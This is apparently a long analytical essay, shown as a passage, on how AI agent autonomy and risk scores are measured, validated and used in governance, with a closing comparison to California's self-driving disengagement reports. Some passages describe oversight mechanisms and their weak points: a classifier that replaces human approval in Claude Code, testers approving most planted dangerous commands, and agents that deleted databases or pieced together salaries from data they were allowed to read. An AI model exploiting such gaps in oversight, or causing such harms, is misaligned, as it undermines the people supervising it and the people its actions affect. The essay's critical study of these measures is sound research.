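The halo effect is the tendency of a general impression to influence several ratings at once. A teacher who likes a pupil, for example, may rate the pupil as both cleverer and better behaved. Similarly, a log full of words such as "exfiltrate" and "disguised" could lead Claude to score a call high on both risk and autonomy.

Even a modest halo effect could make the risk and autonomy scores correlate when true risk and true autonomy are unrelated. If each has a variance of 3, a shared impression with a variance of 1 gives the two scores a correlation of 0.25. Averaging over a group would not remove an impression that applies to a whole kind of work, such as hacking.

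The published averages are evidence against a very strong halo effect between the autonomy and risk scores. Health checks average 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, and the laboratory chemicals have the opposite pattern, so Claude's scores on the two scales do separate when the difference is obvious. A weaker halo effect could still influence scores in the middle of the scale.

More basically, some of the relation between the risk and autonomy scores might come from how they are defined. *AURA-Eval* counts oversight among the conditions that affect severity. If Claude reasons the same way, having a human reviewer lowers both scores. Selecting agents that score high on both would then count the absence of a reviewer twice.

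Researchers could test for both problems by scoring risk and autonomy in separate runs and comparing the results with scores from runs that rate both together. They could also add a user's approvals to finished logs, as in the proposed test of autonomy scores. The approvals would not change the harm from a failed action, so the risk score should stay the same.

### Rating tools instead of calls

In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) measured stakes from tool descriptions rather than logs. Stein, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, collected descriptions of 177,436 tools from public servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to other software. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, sorted the tools into perception tools, which read data; reasoning tools, which analyse it; and action tools, which change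 something outside the agent.

Stein estimated the stakes by having the model match each tool to a work task in O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. An O\*NET survey asks workers how their decisions usually affect other people or their employer's reputation and finances. Stein called an occupation low-stakes if it scored below 50 out of 100, medium from 50 to 75 and high above 75.

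Between November 2024 and February 2026, action tools rose from 27 to 65 per cent of downloads. Most of them support medium-stakes occupations such as computer systems administration. Finance is the main exception, with more action tools in high-stakes occupations than expected from the overall pattern. The number of servers that can make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. The UK AI Security Institute's *How are AI Agents used?*, a summary of the study, notes a concentration in cryptocurrency tools, whose transactions may be irreversible.

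Stein's method uses no data on how an agent behaves, so an impression of the agent's autonomy can't influence the stakes rating. Stein also distinguishes autonomy from capability, and argues that autonomy depends on how people configure an agent, while tools determine what it can do. For example, a tool that sends cryptocurrency is equally powerful whether or not someone confirms each payment.

The two measures disagree on some activities. Stein's scheme classifies retrieving a medical record as perception, the category with the least direct effect on the world, but the same activity has the third-highest risk in Anthropic's table. Stein's scheme treats trades as actions in a high-stakes field, but Anthropic's rater scored them only 2.2. Stein's categories can miss harm to privacy. Anthropic's average for trades may be low because many of them were small or simulated. Neither source has enough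 information to determine which measure is more accurate.

Stein's stakes rating is also rather indirect, because it rates the occupation in which a tool is used. A tool used in a high-stakes occupation may do only a minor part of the job. For example, Stein found that medical tools process images but do not authorise prescriptions. Cohere's *Automation's Early Footprint* (2026) found that only 2.6 per cent of the 696,291 tools it studied could carry out an O\*NET task from start to finish, which suggests that an occupation's rating generally covers much more work than the tool does.

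The stakes ratings depend on matching tools to specific tasks, which is also uncertain. Stein considers this matching less reliable than the classification of tools by whether they perceive, reason or act, on which people agreed with the model 81 per cent of the time. Stein reports that two language models agreed on the task matching less than 70 per cent of the time. The stakes ratings also explain little about where developers build action tools, since the fitted curve accounts for about 3 per cent of the variation between occupations.

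Downloads are only a rough guide to use. They show that someone installed a server, not that an agent called it, and they leave out private tools and many remotely hosted ones. Stein also counts each installation as one use of every tool on the server. If a server has one tool for reading a calendar and nine for editing it, a person who installs the server only to read the calendar adds nine action uses and one perception use. On one of the two download sites, 13 servers account for 79 per cent of downloads, so a few wrong labels could shift the results noticeably. Stein states that the study does not measure risks directly.

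Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* describes a pilot in which three outside groups each used roughly 250,000 conversations with Claude to study their own questions. Benzinga (2026) reports that more than half of the conversations in one study involved people delegating consequential tasks. This is compatible with Anthropic's finding that the vast majority of tool calls are low-risk. For example, help with a job application matters a great deal to the applicant, but each edit to the file could still receive a risk score of 1.

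### Checking the scores against real harm

The obvious way to validate a risk score is to compare it with records of actual harm, such as reported incidents, money lost, and actions that someone later had to reverse. Anthropic's main text reports no such comparison, and nobody appears to have made one for any risk score based on deployment logs.

The closest work uses test environments. *AgentCanary* (2026) lets agents act in a working computer system and checks whether the harm occurred. Its outcome score is close to 1 if the system blocked the harm and close to 0 if most of it happened. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* compares the severity ratings of three language models with a fixed reference, a program that grades an agent's actions by how reversible they are, how far they reach and what privileges they use. The models grade a plain description of the same run without seeing the program's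 answer. Agreement would show that the models can apply the researchers' idea of severity, but not that this idea matches the losses people suffer.

Anthropic could run its February prompt on logs from such environments, where researchers know what each action did. For real deployments it would need its customers' help, since it cannot see what happens after a call.

The comparison also has to match what the score is meant to measure. A test of a severity score should check whether, among actions that went wrong, those with higher scores caused larger losses. People may take the most care over the most dangerous actions, which would then fail least often, so a good severity score could look useless if it were compared with failure rates. To predict total losses, Anthropic would also need a score for the probability of failure.

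Failures may be too rare for a random sample of calls to test the risk scores precisely. If one call in 10,000 led to a recorded loss, a million calls would include only about 100 losses. Among those losses, a correlation of 0.30 between score and size of loss would have a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.11 to 0.47.

It would be more efficient to start from known incidents. Stein cites agents that deleted live databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records. With the companies' permission, researchers could mix logs of such incidents with logs of similar commands that did little or no damage. They would cut off each log just after the command, before any result appeared, and have Claude score them all. If commands that destroyed a database scored no higher than commands that deleted a spare copy, the score would have failed to measure what its wording describes.

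## Whether scores keep their meaning over time and across products

Anthropic plans to extend its February study to see whether people move towards more autonomous and riskier uses of agents. If the average autonomy score for cryptocurrency trades rose from 7.7 to 8.5, the agents might be trading more independently. But Anthropic could have switched to a newer rater that gives the same logs higher scores, or different traders could have started using the API. The rise is evidence of growing autonomy only if the scores have measurement invariance, which means that the same score represents the same thing both times.

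### What a trend requires

Let X be the score, A the agent's actual autonomy and t the edition of the study. The scores are invariant if

P(X | A, t) = P(X | A)

so that two equally autonomous agents have the same chance of each score, whichever edition they appear in. Psychologists usually test a simpler version, in which the expected score is a straight-line function of autonomy:

E(X | A, t) = τ_t + λ_t·A

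Here λ_t is the number of points the rater adds for each unit of autonomy, and τ_t is the score it gives at zero autonomy. If a new rater has the same λ but a τ that is 0.8 higher, trades that used to average 7.7 will average 8.5 even though no agent has changed. If λ also changes, the gaps between groups will widen or narrow. Averages from different editions are comparable only if both λ and τ stay the same.

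Telemetry measures also have to keep their meaning over time. The software may time a 45-minute turn accurately in both October and January, but if the model became faster in between, the January turn contains more unsupervised work.

### The share of directive conversations

The Anthropic Economic Index has sorted Claude.ai conversations into the same five types since its first edition. Automated use includes directive conversations and feedback loops, in which the user hands over a task and then comments on the results. The other three types are augmented, or collaborative, use. The table shows the series so far. The last augmented figure comes from the marketing news site PPC Land.

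| Data from | Directive | All automated | Augmented | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 and January 2025 | 27% | 41% | 56% | First edition |
| August 2025 | 39% | 49% | 47% | Sonnet 4 as rater; web search and Research mode; a broader user base |
| November 2025 | 32% | 45% | 52% | Sonnet 4.5 as rater; file creation, memory and Skills |
| February 2026 | Not in main text | Not in main text | 53% | Less coding and coursework, more personal use, more casual users |
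| Spring 2026 | Not in main text | Not in main text | Not in main text | Continuous sampling; chat pooled with another product |

In September 2025, Appel and colleagues presented the rise in directive use to 39 per cent as users "entrusting Claude with more autonomy". They ruled out a change in the mix of tasks as the explanation, because directive use had grown in a wide range of occupations. They also tested whether the rise came from replacing Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4 as the rater, by having Sonnet 3.7 rate the August conversations too. Sonnet 3.7's ratings also showed a significant rise, but they put automated use at 45 per cent instead of 49.

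Automated use therefore seems to have risen between January and August, but the size of the rise is uncertain. It was eight points if Sonnet 4 rated the August data and four if Sonnet 3.7 did.

A four-point difference between raters matters even more for the November data. Sonnet 4.5 classified 45 per cent of use as automated in November, the same share as Sonnet 3.7 did in August. If Sonnet 4.5 classifies conversations as Sonnet 3.7 did, automated use did not fall. If it classifies them as Sonnet 4 did, automated use fell by four points, and if it classifies four points more use as automated than Sonnet 4 would, automated use fell by eight. Appel and colleagues mention the new rater in a footnote and call such effects modest, but their main text includes no second rating of the November data. They suggest that the new features made people work more collaboratively, and conclude that the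 August spike overstated the speed of a real trend towards automation.

Some of the change in directive use may come from where the rater draws the line between directive conversations and feedback loops, the other kind of automated use. The share of feedback loops, found by subtracting directive from automated use, went from 14 per cent to 10 and then to 13. A conversation in which someone asks for a report and then requests one correction could fit either label, so a rater that counts conversations with slightly more back-and-forth as directive will find more directive use and fewer feedback loops. This could explain up to 4 of the 12 points by which directive use rose, and up to 3 of the 7 by which it fell.

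The users also changed. Appel and colleagues thought the August rise might mean people were growing more confident about delegating whole tasks. But in the index's March 2026 edition, Anthropic found that people who had signed up at least six months earlier were much less likely than newer users to use Claude directively. If that was already true in 2025, an influx of new users would have raised the directive share even if nobody delegated more as they gained experience.

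The March edition adds to the evidence that automation and autonomy are different. Between November and February, collaborative use on Claude.ai rose slightly, which would suggest less autonomy if the two were the same, but the average score on the index's separate autonomy item also rose slightly. Both changes may partly reflect a different mix of conversations. Coursework fell from 19 to 12 per cent, partly because some students were on holiday, and personal use rose from 35 to 42 per cent. The change in the autonomy item is statistically significant, but with a million conversations in each sample, that rules out little besides sampling error. Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (2026) describes the classification system as the same as before, but a different model could still have done the rating.

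The automated share of API use was about three quarters in November and had fallen sharply by February. PPC Land attributes the drop to a change in how workflows are classified, which is plausible given Anthropic's description of the traffic. Claude Code had come to supply a large share of the sample, and it splits coding work into small API calls that are labeled separately. A job that a programmer hands over may now appear in the data as many separate requests, even though it is no less automated.

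For the June 2026 edition, Anthropic replaced its seven-day samples with continuous ones, which show how much the timing of a sample can matter. Personal use rises from around 35 per cent on weekdays to just under 50 per cent at weekends. On 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, conversations about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. A seven-day sample always includes one weekend, so the weekly cycle does not distort it, but its results can still depend on whether it coincides with exams, holidays or a tax deadline.

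The June edition also pools chat with Cowork, an Anthropic product that makes agents more accessible. If 30 per cent of chats and 60 per cent of Cowork conversations were directive, and Cowork supplied a tenth of the total, pooling alone would raise the directive share to 33 per cent. The autonomy scale was described in January as running from active collaboration to full delegation, and in June as running from "none" to "extreme". If the prompt changed too, the January average of 3.4 is not comparable with the June scores.

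### The longest turns in Claude Code

Turn length comes from telemetry, so a change of rater cannot explain why its 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 and then fell to about 42. Meanwhile, Anthropic found that the median stayed between 40 and 55 seconds and that nearly every percentile below the 99th was also fairly stable.

The finding that Claude Code works autonomously for longer depends on the choice of percentile, because the longest 1 in 1,000 turns grew while the median stayed flat. A typical session has about four turns, so a turn that long comes up about once in 250 sessions. Anthropic argues that the longest turns show where autonomy is heading, and that new, inexperienced users kept the median flat. That may be right, but new users affect the longest turns too.

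A rough calculation shows how much new users could lower the 99.9th percentile of turn length. Suppose the share of turns longer than t minutes is inversely proportional to the square of t, so that turns over 90 minutes are a quarter as common as turns over 45. If new users doubled the number of turns but never ran a long one, the 99.9th percentile would drop from 45 minutes to 32, even if existing users changed nothing. The actual drop was much smaller, although the number of users doubled. New users may have run some long turns, or fewer turns overall than existing users did. Existing users may also have kept running longer turns, in which case their use was still becoming more autonomous while the published figure fell.

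The same assumption helps test Anthropic's argument that smooth growth across model releases points to more than capability. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in late November, in the middle of the period. If a new model's turns had a 99.9th percentile of 45 minutes from its release, compared with 25 for the old model, and another quarter of all turns moved to it each month, the overall figure would go from 25 minutes to 31, 36, 41 and finally 45. The curve would rise without a jump even though only capability had improved.

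A jump would be more likely if nearly everyone switched to a new model on release day. Anthropic could strengthen its argument by plotting each model's turns separately. If the longest turns grew month after month on a single model, the cause could be product improvements or a change in who chose that model, but not better model capability.

The meaning of a minute also changes with the product. Subagents, which are helpers the main agent can run in parallel, shorten turns without reducing the user's trust, as faster models do. Three subagents working for 15 minutes may do what one agent would do in 45. Faster models and subagents would therefore both make Anthropic's figures understate the growth in unsupervised work. But a turn can also last half an hour because the user's computer is slow to run a set of tests, without Claude deciding anything in that time. A steadier measure would add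 up the working time of all subagents and leave out time spent waiting for other software.

### When the mix of users changes

The average auto-approval rate can fall even when the rate rises in every group of users. In this invented example, both new and experienced users auto-approve slightly more often than before, but the average falls because new users, who auto-approve less often, now make up a much larger share of the total.

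| | New users | Experienced users | New users' share of sessions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 20% | 40% | 50% | 30% |
| After | 22% | 42% | 80% | 26% |

Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. The change in mix alone would have lowered the average from 30 to 24 per cent, and the change in behaviour then raised it to 26. To isolate behaviour, researchers can reweight each period to the same mix:

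standardised rate = Σ w_k·r_kt

where r_kt is the rate for group k in period t, and w_k is a fixed weight. With equal weights, the rate rises from 30 to 32 per cent. When groups change by different amounts, the result depends on the weights, so researchers should choose them before they see the trend.

A change in the mix of work may also have affected the average in Claude Code. Anthropic estimated that the value of the average session rose by 27 per cent between October 2025 and April 2026, but that sessions spent building, operating and fixing software rose in value by 43, 34 and 32 per cent respectively. Either other kinds of work gained less, or sessions shifted towards less valuable work. The mix did change, with the share of sessions spent fixing code falling from 33 to 19 per cent. A trend in who makes the decisions would also have to be adjusted for the mix of work if people delegate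 more in some kinds of work than in others.

Reweighting works only for groups that researchers can identify, so Anthropic can't adjust the February API scores for users' experience.

Following the same people over time removes many of these differences, including some that nobody has measured. It would also help explain why auto-approval is more common among experienced users. Suppose 100 people start using Claude Code, and 20 of them auto-approve from the start. If 16 of those 20 and 24 of the other 80 are still using it months later, the auto-approval rate among remaining users will have doubled to 40 per cent (16 of 40), even though nobody changed their habits.

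Anthropic recognises this problem in its March finding that long-standing users have more successful conversations. The difference is about five percentage points, or four after controlling for task, model, use case and country, but the data leave out people who gave up on Claude. Measuring how each user changes over a period when they were active would deal with these dropouts, but the rater, the model and the product could still change during that period.

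### Comparing products

In the June edition of the index, Claude Code sessions average 0.37 points higher for autonomy on the five-point scale than chat and Cowork conversations. Anthropic attributes about two thirds of the gap to people delegating more on the same tasks, and the rest to a different mix of outputs. For example, the median conversation that produces a blog post takes 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat and Cowork, but a single prompt in Claude Code. The choice of model does not fully explain the gap, because Claude Code sessions still average 0.26 points higher among conversations that use Sonnet.

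These adjustments account for differences in the work and the model, but Claude, as the rater, might still score the two kinds of log differently because of their format. A Claude Code log is full of commands and file edits, while a chat log is mostly dialogue. Researchers could remove the technical records from some Claude Code logs, keeping the user's messages and a plain account of each choice Claude made, and have Claude score them again. If the scores fell, the format would account for part of the gap.

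People who choose Claude Code may also delegate more in other products. Anthropic could test this by comparing how much autonomy the same person gives Claude in Claude.ai, Cowork and Claude Code. For its survey, it linked about 9,700 people to samples of their sessions across these products.

### When a default changes

Claude Code originally asked for approval before every file write and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Users who wanted fewer interruptions had to change a setting, so a session on full auto-approve meant that someone had chosen to give the agent more latitude. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an alternative in which a classifier model checks the agent's actions in place of a human approver. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on several plans on 14 August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now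 the default in Claude Code* (2026).

A session without approval prompts may now mean only that the user never opened the settings, and a classifier may still be checking the agent's actions. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. A manual approval in auto mode can therefore mean that the classifier has repeatedly blocked the agent, whereas it used to be a sign of ordinary use.

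Manual approval also varied between users before the change. In June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active command-line users had created a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. Auto mode suspends the broadest rules. A user who has such a rule and switches from manual approval to auto mode may therefore be giving the agent less freedom, while an indicator based on approval modes would record more autonomy.

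The meaning of an approval can change within a session. Users approve 97 per cent of prompts. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Testers blocked about 17 per cent of these commands early in a session, but about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than real users. Still, the decline suggests that people check prompts less carefully later in a session.

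Anyone who extends the auto-approval or turn-length series past August 2026 should treat the new default as a break. Anthropic can estimate the size of the break because Enterprise customers kept the old default at first. Suppose that, during the changeover, the share of sessions without prompts rises from 40 to 75 per cent on Team plans and from 38 to 40 per cent on Enterprise plans. If the two shares would otherwise have risen by the same amount, the new default added 33 points on Team plans. The two-point rise on Enterprise plans is the better guide to whether people became more willing to delegate.

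### Linking one rater to the next

Exam boards have a similar problem when they replace a version of a test. They often repeat some old questions in the new version so they can tell whether lower scores come from a harder test or weaker students. For autonomy scores, the equivalent would be a fixed set of anchor transcripts that every new rater scores before replacing the old one.

Suppose the old rater gives the anchors an average of 5.0 with a standard deviation of 2.0, and the new rater gives them 5.6 and 2.5. A simple conversion is

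X_old = 5.0 + (2.0 / 2.5)·(X_new − 5.6)

so a 7.7 from the new rater corresponds to about 6.7 on the old scale. For labels such as "directive", researchers would instead use a table showing how often each old label matches each new one.

Anthropic would need anchors that it is allowed to keep. The public sessions in SWE-chat would work for coding, although later raters might have been trained on them. Anchors can also become outdated. A set from 2025 contains no sessions in auto mode, so two raters could agree on every session in it and still disagree about current sessions.

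Running both the old and new raters on the latest data avoids that problem, and Appel and colleagues did this for August 2025. Only a sample of the million conversations needs to be rated twice. If two raters labelled the same 5,000 conversations and disagreed on 10 per cent of them, the estimated difference between their automation shares would have a 95 per cent margin of error of at most about 0.9 points. That would have been precise enough to show whether the change of rater could explain November's four-point fall.

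The overlap has to take place before the old model is retired, and each change of rater adds error. Four independent links with a margin of 0.9 points each would give a combined margin of 1.8. Overlap also does not show which rater is right. If Sonnet 4.5 rates conversations more accurately than Sonnet 3.7, converting its results to the older scale would preserve the older model's mistakes. It would then be better to have Sonnet 4.5 rate whichever earlier conversations Anthropic still holds, and to have people label a sample from each period to check that Sonnet 4.5 is equally accurate in both.

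## Using autonomy and risk scores in governance

Even if Anthropic linked its raters so well that a 7.7 meant the same thing every year, a regulator who required human approval for every agent scoring above 7 could still do harm. Approvers might click without reading, and some firms might move their agents to a provider that publishes no scores. Psychologists disagree about whether such results count against the validity of a score or only against the rule that uses it.

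### Whether consequences belong to validity

Messick treated the consequences of using a test as part of its validity, but he counted them against the test only when they came from a fault in the measurement. Suppose a firm's staff check an agent's orders in a separate program. The log omits their review, so the agent gets a high autonomy score, and a rule then requires the firm to add a redundant approval step. That burden is evidence against the score, because the score left out part of what it was meant to measure. If the rule burdens a firm whose agents do run unsupervised, the burden may be a reason to change the rule, but it isn't evidence against the score.

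Kane's view is broader because it calls for validating how scores are used as well as how they are interpreted. Anyone who says a score is suitable for deciding which agents need approval is also claiming that those decisions do more good than harm, and has to support that claim.

Borsboom and his colleagues separate the question of whether a score is valid from the question of what happens when people use it. An accurate autonomy score might help thieves find unsupervised trading agents, but that would not make it less accurate. W. James Popham, an American specialist in educational testing, took a similar position in a 1997 article on consequences subtitled "Right Concern—Wrong Concept". He wanted people to study how tests affect the people who take them, but he thought that calling this validity would muddle the useful idea that validity is about whether scores support accurate inferences.

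Popham, Borsboom and Kane would all want evidence that the score measures autonomy and that the rule is a good one, so a regulator has much the same work to do on either view. Kane would count both as part of validity, while Popham and Borsboom would count only the first. The definition mostly affects who has to do the work. If validity covers only the measurement, a company can call its score valid and leave the case for the rule to whoever writes it. On Kane's view, a company that recommends a policy based on its scores has to defend the policy too.

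### Rules on human approval

In its February study, Anthropic advised governments not to require human approval of every action, arguing that this would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. The argument is based on telemetry from Claude Code, where experienced users auto-approve more but also interrupt more. It makes little use of the 1-to-10 autonomy and risk scores.

A month later, Anthropic presented the argument to the US government. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), had requested information on "Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents" (docket NIST-2025-0035). In its reply of 9 March, Anthropic (2026) cited the study and concluded that oversight "has not decreased, it has moved". It recommended making agents easier to follow and interrupt rather than adding finer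 permission prompts, while keeping approval of single actions as a backstop.

The interruption figures don't show that oversight has merely shifted from approving actions to interrupting them. Claude Code users refuse about 3 per cent of approval prompts. Assuming two prompts per turn, someone approving by hand would refuse at least one action in about 6 per cent of turns. Full auto-approve removes all of those refusals, but the interruption rate is only about four points higher among experienced users than among new ones. Many refusals and interruptions also have nothing to do with safety. The more important comparison is how often each kind of oversight stops a harmful action, which the study did not measure.

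Anthropic's experiment with paid testers is better evidence for its doubts about approval. The testers let through more than four in five dangerous commands, even early in a session. This shows that approval is weak, but not that watching and interrupting works better. To compare the two fairly, researchers would need to plant the same dangerous commands in sessions that use each method and count how many of the commands people catch in time.

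The evidence also comes overwhelmingly from software engineering. Anthropic points out that software is unusually easy to supervise this way, because people can test and review code before releasing it. A nurse may have no chance to catch wrong instructions before an agent sends them to a patient, so a rule for medical agents would need evidence from medicine.

The submission also describes harms that scores for single tool calls would probably miss. In one example, an agent barred from the personnel system works out employees' salaries by combining budgets, public information and offer letters, all of which it is allowed to read. A rater might reasonably give each call a risk score of 2, because the harm comes from the combination.

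A month after the submission, Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) cited the same study's figures on clarifying questions as a sign that training Claude to pause on ambiguous tasks had worked. Claude asks these questions in 16.4 per cent of turns on the most complex tasks, more than twice its rate on the simplest. But this compares easy and hard tasks for a model that has already had the training. To show that the training had an effect, Anthropic would need to run a version of Claude without it on the same tasks, and ideally check whether the extra questions were worth asking.

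### Certificates for agents

Feng and colleagues propose that a third party, such as the UK AI Security Institute or METR, issue "autonomy certificates" to developers before deployment. A certificate gives the highest of their five autonomy levels at which an agent can operate with a particular model, set of tools and environment.

To get a certificate, a developer gives a third party a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent behaves at a given level of autonomy and no higher. The third party runs private tests and issues the certificate or asks for a revised agent or case. Other developers and other agents can read the certificate in the agent's metadata. If the developer adds a tool or moves the agent to a new environment, it needs to renew the certificate.

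Feng and colleagues propose a test that sets an agent's autonomy level by the least help it needs to pass. The result is weak evidence of a limit on how autonomously the agent will behave in deployment. For example, an agent might accept feedback but never ask for it. If it gets 40 per cent of its tasks wrong alone but passes when a user offers advice, the evaluator would place it at level 3, where an agent is supposed to consult its user. In deployment, it would carry on alone and keep making mistakes. To certify a maximum level, evaluators would have to check whether the agent ever goes ahead without the user involvement that level requires, for instance when the user is away.

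Even a correct autonomy level can be a poor guide to risk. Feng and colleagues consider a level 5 agent that can earn money by itself about as risky as a level 4 agent that can do so after one simple approval. They also count other AI systems as possible users, so an agent could qualify for level 4 with no person involved if a second model approves every consequential action.

Renewing certificates would be a practical problem. Anthropic describes Claude Code as a product that improves daily, so its certificate would lapse almost immediately unless the issuer cleared small updates quickly, as Feng and colleagues suggest. Usage data could help the issuer choose which updates to examine. If the share of actions taken without approval jumped after an update, the issuer would have good reason to retest the agent.

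### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act defines an AI system partly as one "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". This definition helps determine which systems the Act covers, but it includes no scale for measuring autonomy. The Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems to suit their level of autonomy, and it lists autonomy among the factors the European Commission may consider when deciding whether a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk.

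None of these provisions sets a threshold for autonomy. A system counts as high-risk mainly because of the product it belongs to or the field in which people use it, such as hiring. The Act has a numerical threshold for general-purpose models, 10²⁵ operations of training compute, but that measures the resources used to train a model. No law or published standard appears to set a threshold for autonomy measured in use. A company that has to match its oversight to an agent's autonomy must therefore choose its own measure and justify it.

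Public benchmarks would not help the company much. Caban cites a comparison of 194,955 benchmark questions with the Act's list of model capabilities, in which no question covered evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development.

Companies' own safety frameworks come closer to setting a threshold. Feng and colleagues point out that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both used the ability to complete certain tasks autonomously as a sign of higher risk. But the companies assess this ability by testing models, so the threshold concerns what a model can do. A deployment could stay far below that threshold, or could be dangerous without reaching it if it is poorly supervised.

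### A score for developers

GitKraken, which makes tools for programmers, already sells a score with autonomy in its name. GitKraken's *Agent Autonomy Score* rates the developer who uses an agent, on a scale from 0 to 100, and managers see the results. The score is

min(I / P90, 1) × 100 × M

where I is the developer's intensity, a total of tool results from sessions that used at least ten tools. P90 is the intensity that only a tenth of the organisation's active developers exceed, and M is a "maturity factor" with a default of 0.75.

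At the default setting, nobody can score more than 75. If P90 is 400 tool results, a developer with 200 scores 37.5. If everyone in the organisation then doubles their use, P90 rises to 800 and that developer, now with 400, still scores 37.5. The score is therefore useful for ranking colleagues but not for measuring whether the organisation as a whole is giving agents more work. GitKraken nevertheless also presents it to executives as a trend line.

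The ten-tool rule is ambiguous because GitKraken describes it as both ten tool calls and ten distinct tools. A session with 50 edits that used only three kinds of tool would meet the first version but not the second. Under either version, a developer who runs nine-tool sessions all day gets no credit for them. Work done in the coding tool Cursor also gets no credit, because Cursor's data lack the necessary detail.

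More fundamentally, the formula leaves out supervision. It treats a developer who reads and approves each of 50 actions the same as one who goes to lunch while the agent works. Under most definitions that researchers use, only the second developer has given the agent much autonomy.

GitKraken advises managers to flag low scorers as a gap, train them to "give Claude a goal, let it run", and pair them with high scorers. It reasons that more autonomous sessions save more time, and says that most productivity gains correlate with this score, but its description gives no figures. It concedes that a 50-tool session that achieved nothing outscores a 10-tool session that shipped a feature. To justify the advice, GitKraken would need to show that developers who raise their scores after training then deliver more working software, with no more faults, than similar developers without the training.

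### What a cut-off catches

Governance decisions are often yes or no, and turning a score into such a decision has drawbacks that depend on how rare the problem is. Suppose 200 of 10,000 deployments are of concern, and a cut-off on the score catches 80 per cent of them and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest.

| | Of concern | Not of concern | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 | 490 | 650 |
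| Not flagged | 40 | 9,310 | 9,350 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Only 160 of the 650 flags, or 25 per cent, are right. In general, the share of correct flags is

π·Se / (π·Se + (1 − π)(1 − Sp))

where π is now the share of deployments that are of concern, and Se and Sp are the score's sensitivity and specificity, here 0.80 and 0.95. If only 20 deployments were of concern, the same score would be right about 3 per cent of the time.

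Whether 25 per cent is good enough depends on what a flag triggers. If it triggers an hour of human review, the score is very useful, because 650 hours of review would find about 160 of the 200, compared with about 13 if reviewers chose deployments at random. But suspending a customer's agent after every flag would wrongly cut off service to 490 customers.

A second check can help a lot if its errors are independent of the first check's. With the same error rates, it would confirm 128 of the 160 correct flags and only about 25 of the 490 wrong ones, so 84 per cent of the confirmed flags would be right. Running the same model over the same log again would help much less, because the model would tend to repeat its errors.

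### California's disengagement reports

For more than a decade from 2014, California required companies testing self-driving cars on its public roads to report "disengagements" to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), as an official measure of how often people had to step in. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) defines a disengagement as a deactivation of the autonomous mode when the technology failed, or when safety required the test driver to take control immediately. For a car with no driver, it was a deactivation required for the safety of the vehicle, its occupants or the public.

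The reports covered less than many readers may have assumed. According to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026), companies left out tests in simulation, on private roads and in other states. They also left out cars operating under deployment permits, so the reports did not cover the commercial service that the tests were meant to prepare for.

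Companies also had to decide for themselves when safety "required" a driver to act. Insurance Journal's *Why Safety Numbers on Driverless Cars Don’t Add Up* (2018) says they had "considerable leeway", and one might report an event that another ignored. Google replayed 69 safety-related takeovers in a simulator. Fortune (2016) reported that the car would have touched something in 13 of them, and that Google's software would have been at fault in ten. The same year of driving could therefore yield a count of 69, 13 or 10.

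The most extreme case is Apple, which counted every takeover by a driver or by the software between April 2017 and June 2018. It recorded 76,557 in 24,604 miles, or about three per mile. From July 2018, it counted only "important disengagements", which might have led to an accident or a breach of traffic rules. It recorded 28 of these in 56,135 miles, or one every 2,005 miles, according to MacRumors' *Apple's Self-Driving Car Performance May Not Be So Bad After All* (2019). Almost all of a change that large must come from the new definition, though the cars may also have improved.

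The written explanations were not much help. Khan, LeMaster and Najm analysed the 2022 and 2023 reports for the US Department of Transportation in *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)* (2024). The DMV had given companies no set categories of cause, and the detail they provided varied widely. Only 4 per cent of the reports had distinct descriptions. Human drivers started 86 per cent of disengagements on average, some of them "out of an abundance of caution". An earlier study that Khan and colleagues review had to discard about 147,000 reports from two companies, partly because the companies gave "operator takeover" as the cause of every human takeover.

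People still used the figures to rank companies. Waymo (2019) announced that its disengagement rate had halved to 0.09 per 1,000 miles, or one every 11,017 miles. Kyle Vogt, then chief executive of its rival Cruise, had predicted that his company would soon be "in the number one spot". Waymo later said the measure "does not provide relevant insights", according to Fenwick's *Autonomous Vehicle Reporting Data Is Driving AV Innovation Right Off the Road*. Vogt later complained that it led companies to test and give demonstrations in easier places, as Jalopnik's *Cruise CTO Says Safety Reporting For Self-Driving Cars Is Broken* reported.

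Suppose a company's cars disengage once every 10,000 miles on motorways and once every 500 miles in cities. With 90,000 motorway miles and 10,000 city miles, the company reports one disengagement about every 3,400 miles. If it moves 9,000 of the city miles to motorways, it reports one about every 8,400 miles with the same cars.

The DMV itself used the reports more modestly, to discuss problems with manufacturers and to summarise a company's testing when the company applied to go driverless. California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) proposed keeping the measure but repairing it with standard categories and monthly reports. Companies would have had to count every unplanned disengagement, even when a simulation later suggested that it had been unnecessary.

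Companies objected, arguing that collision rates compared with those of human drivers were a more direct measure of safety. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2024), a carmakers' group, had already questioned whether disengagements were valid for assessing safety. The DMV gave way, and California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* drops disengagements altogether. The state adopted the new rules on 28 April 2026. Companies now report three kinds of event in addition to crashes and miles travelled.

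| New measure | What counts |
|---|---|
| System failure | A test driver takes over because a malfunction keeps the system from driving reliably |
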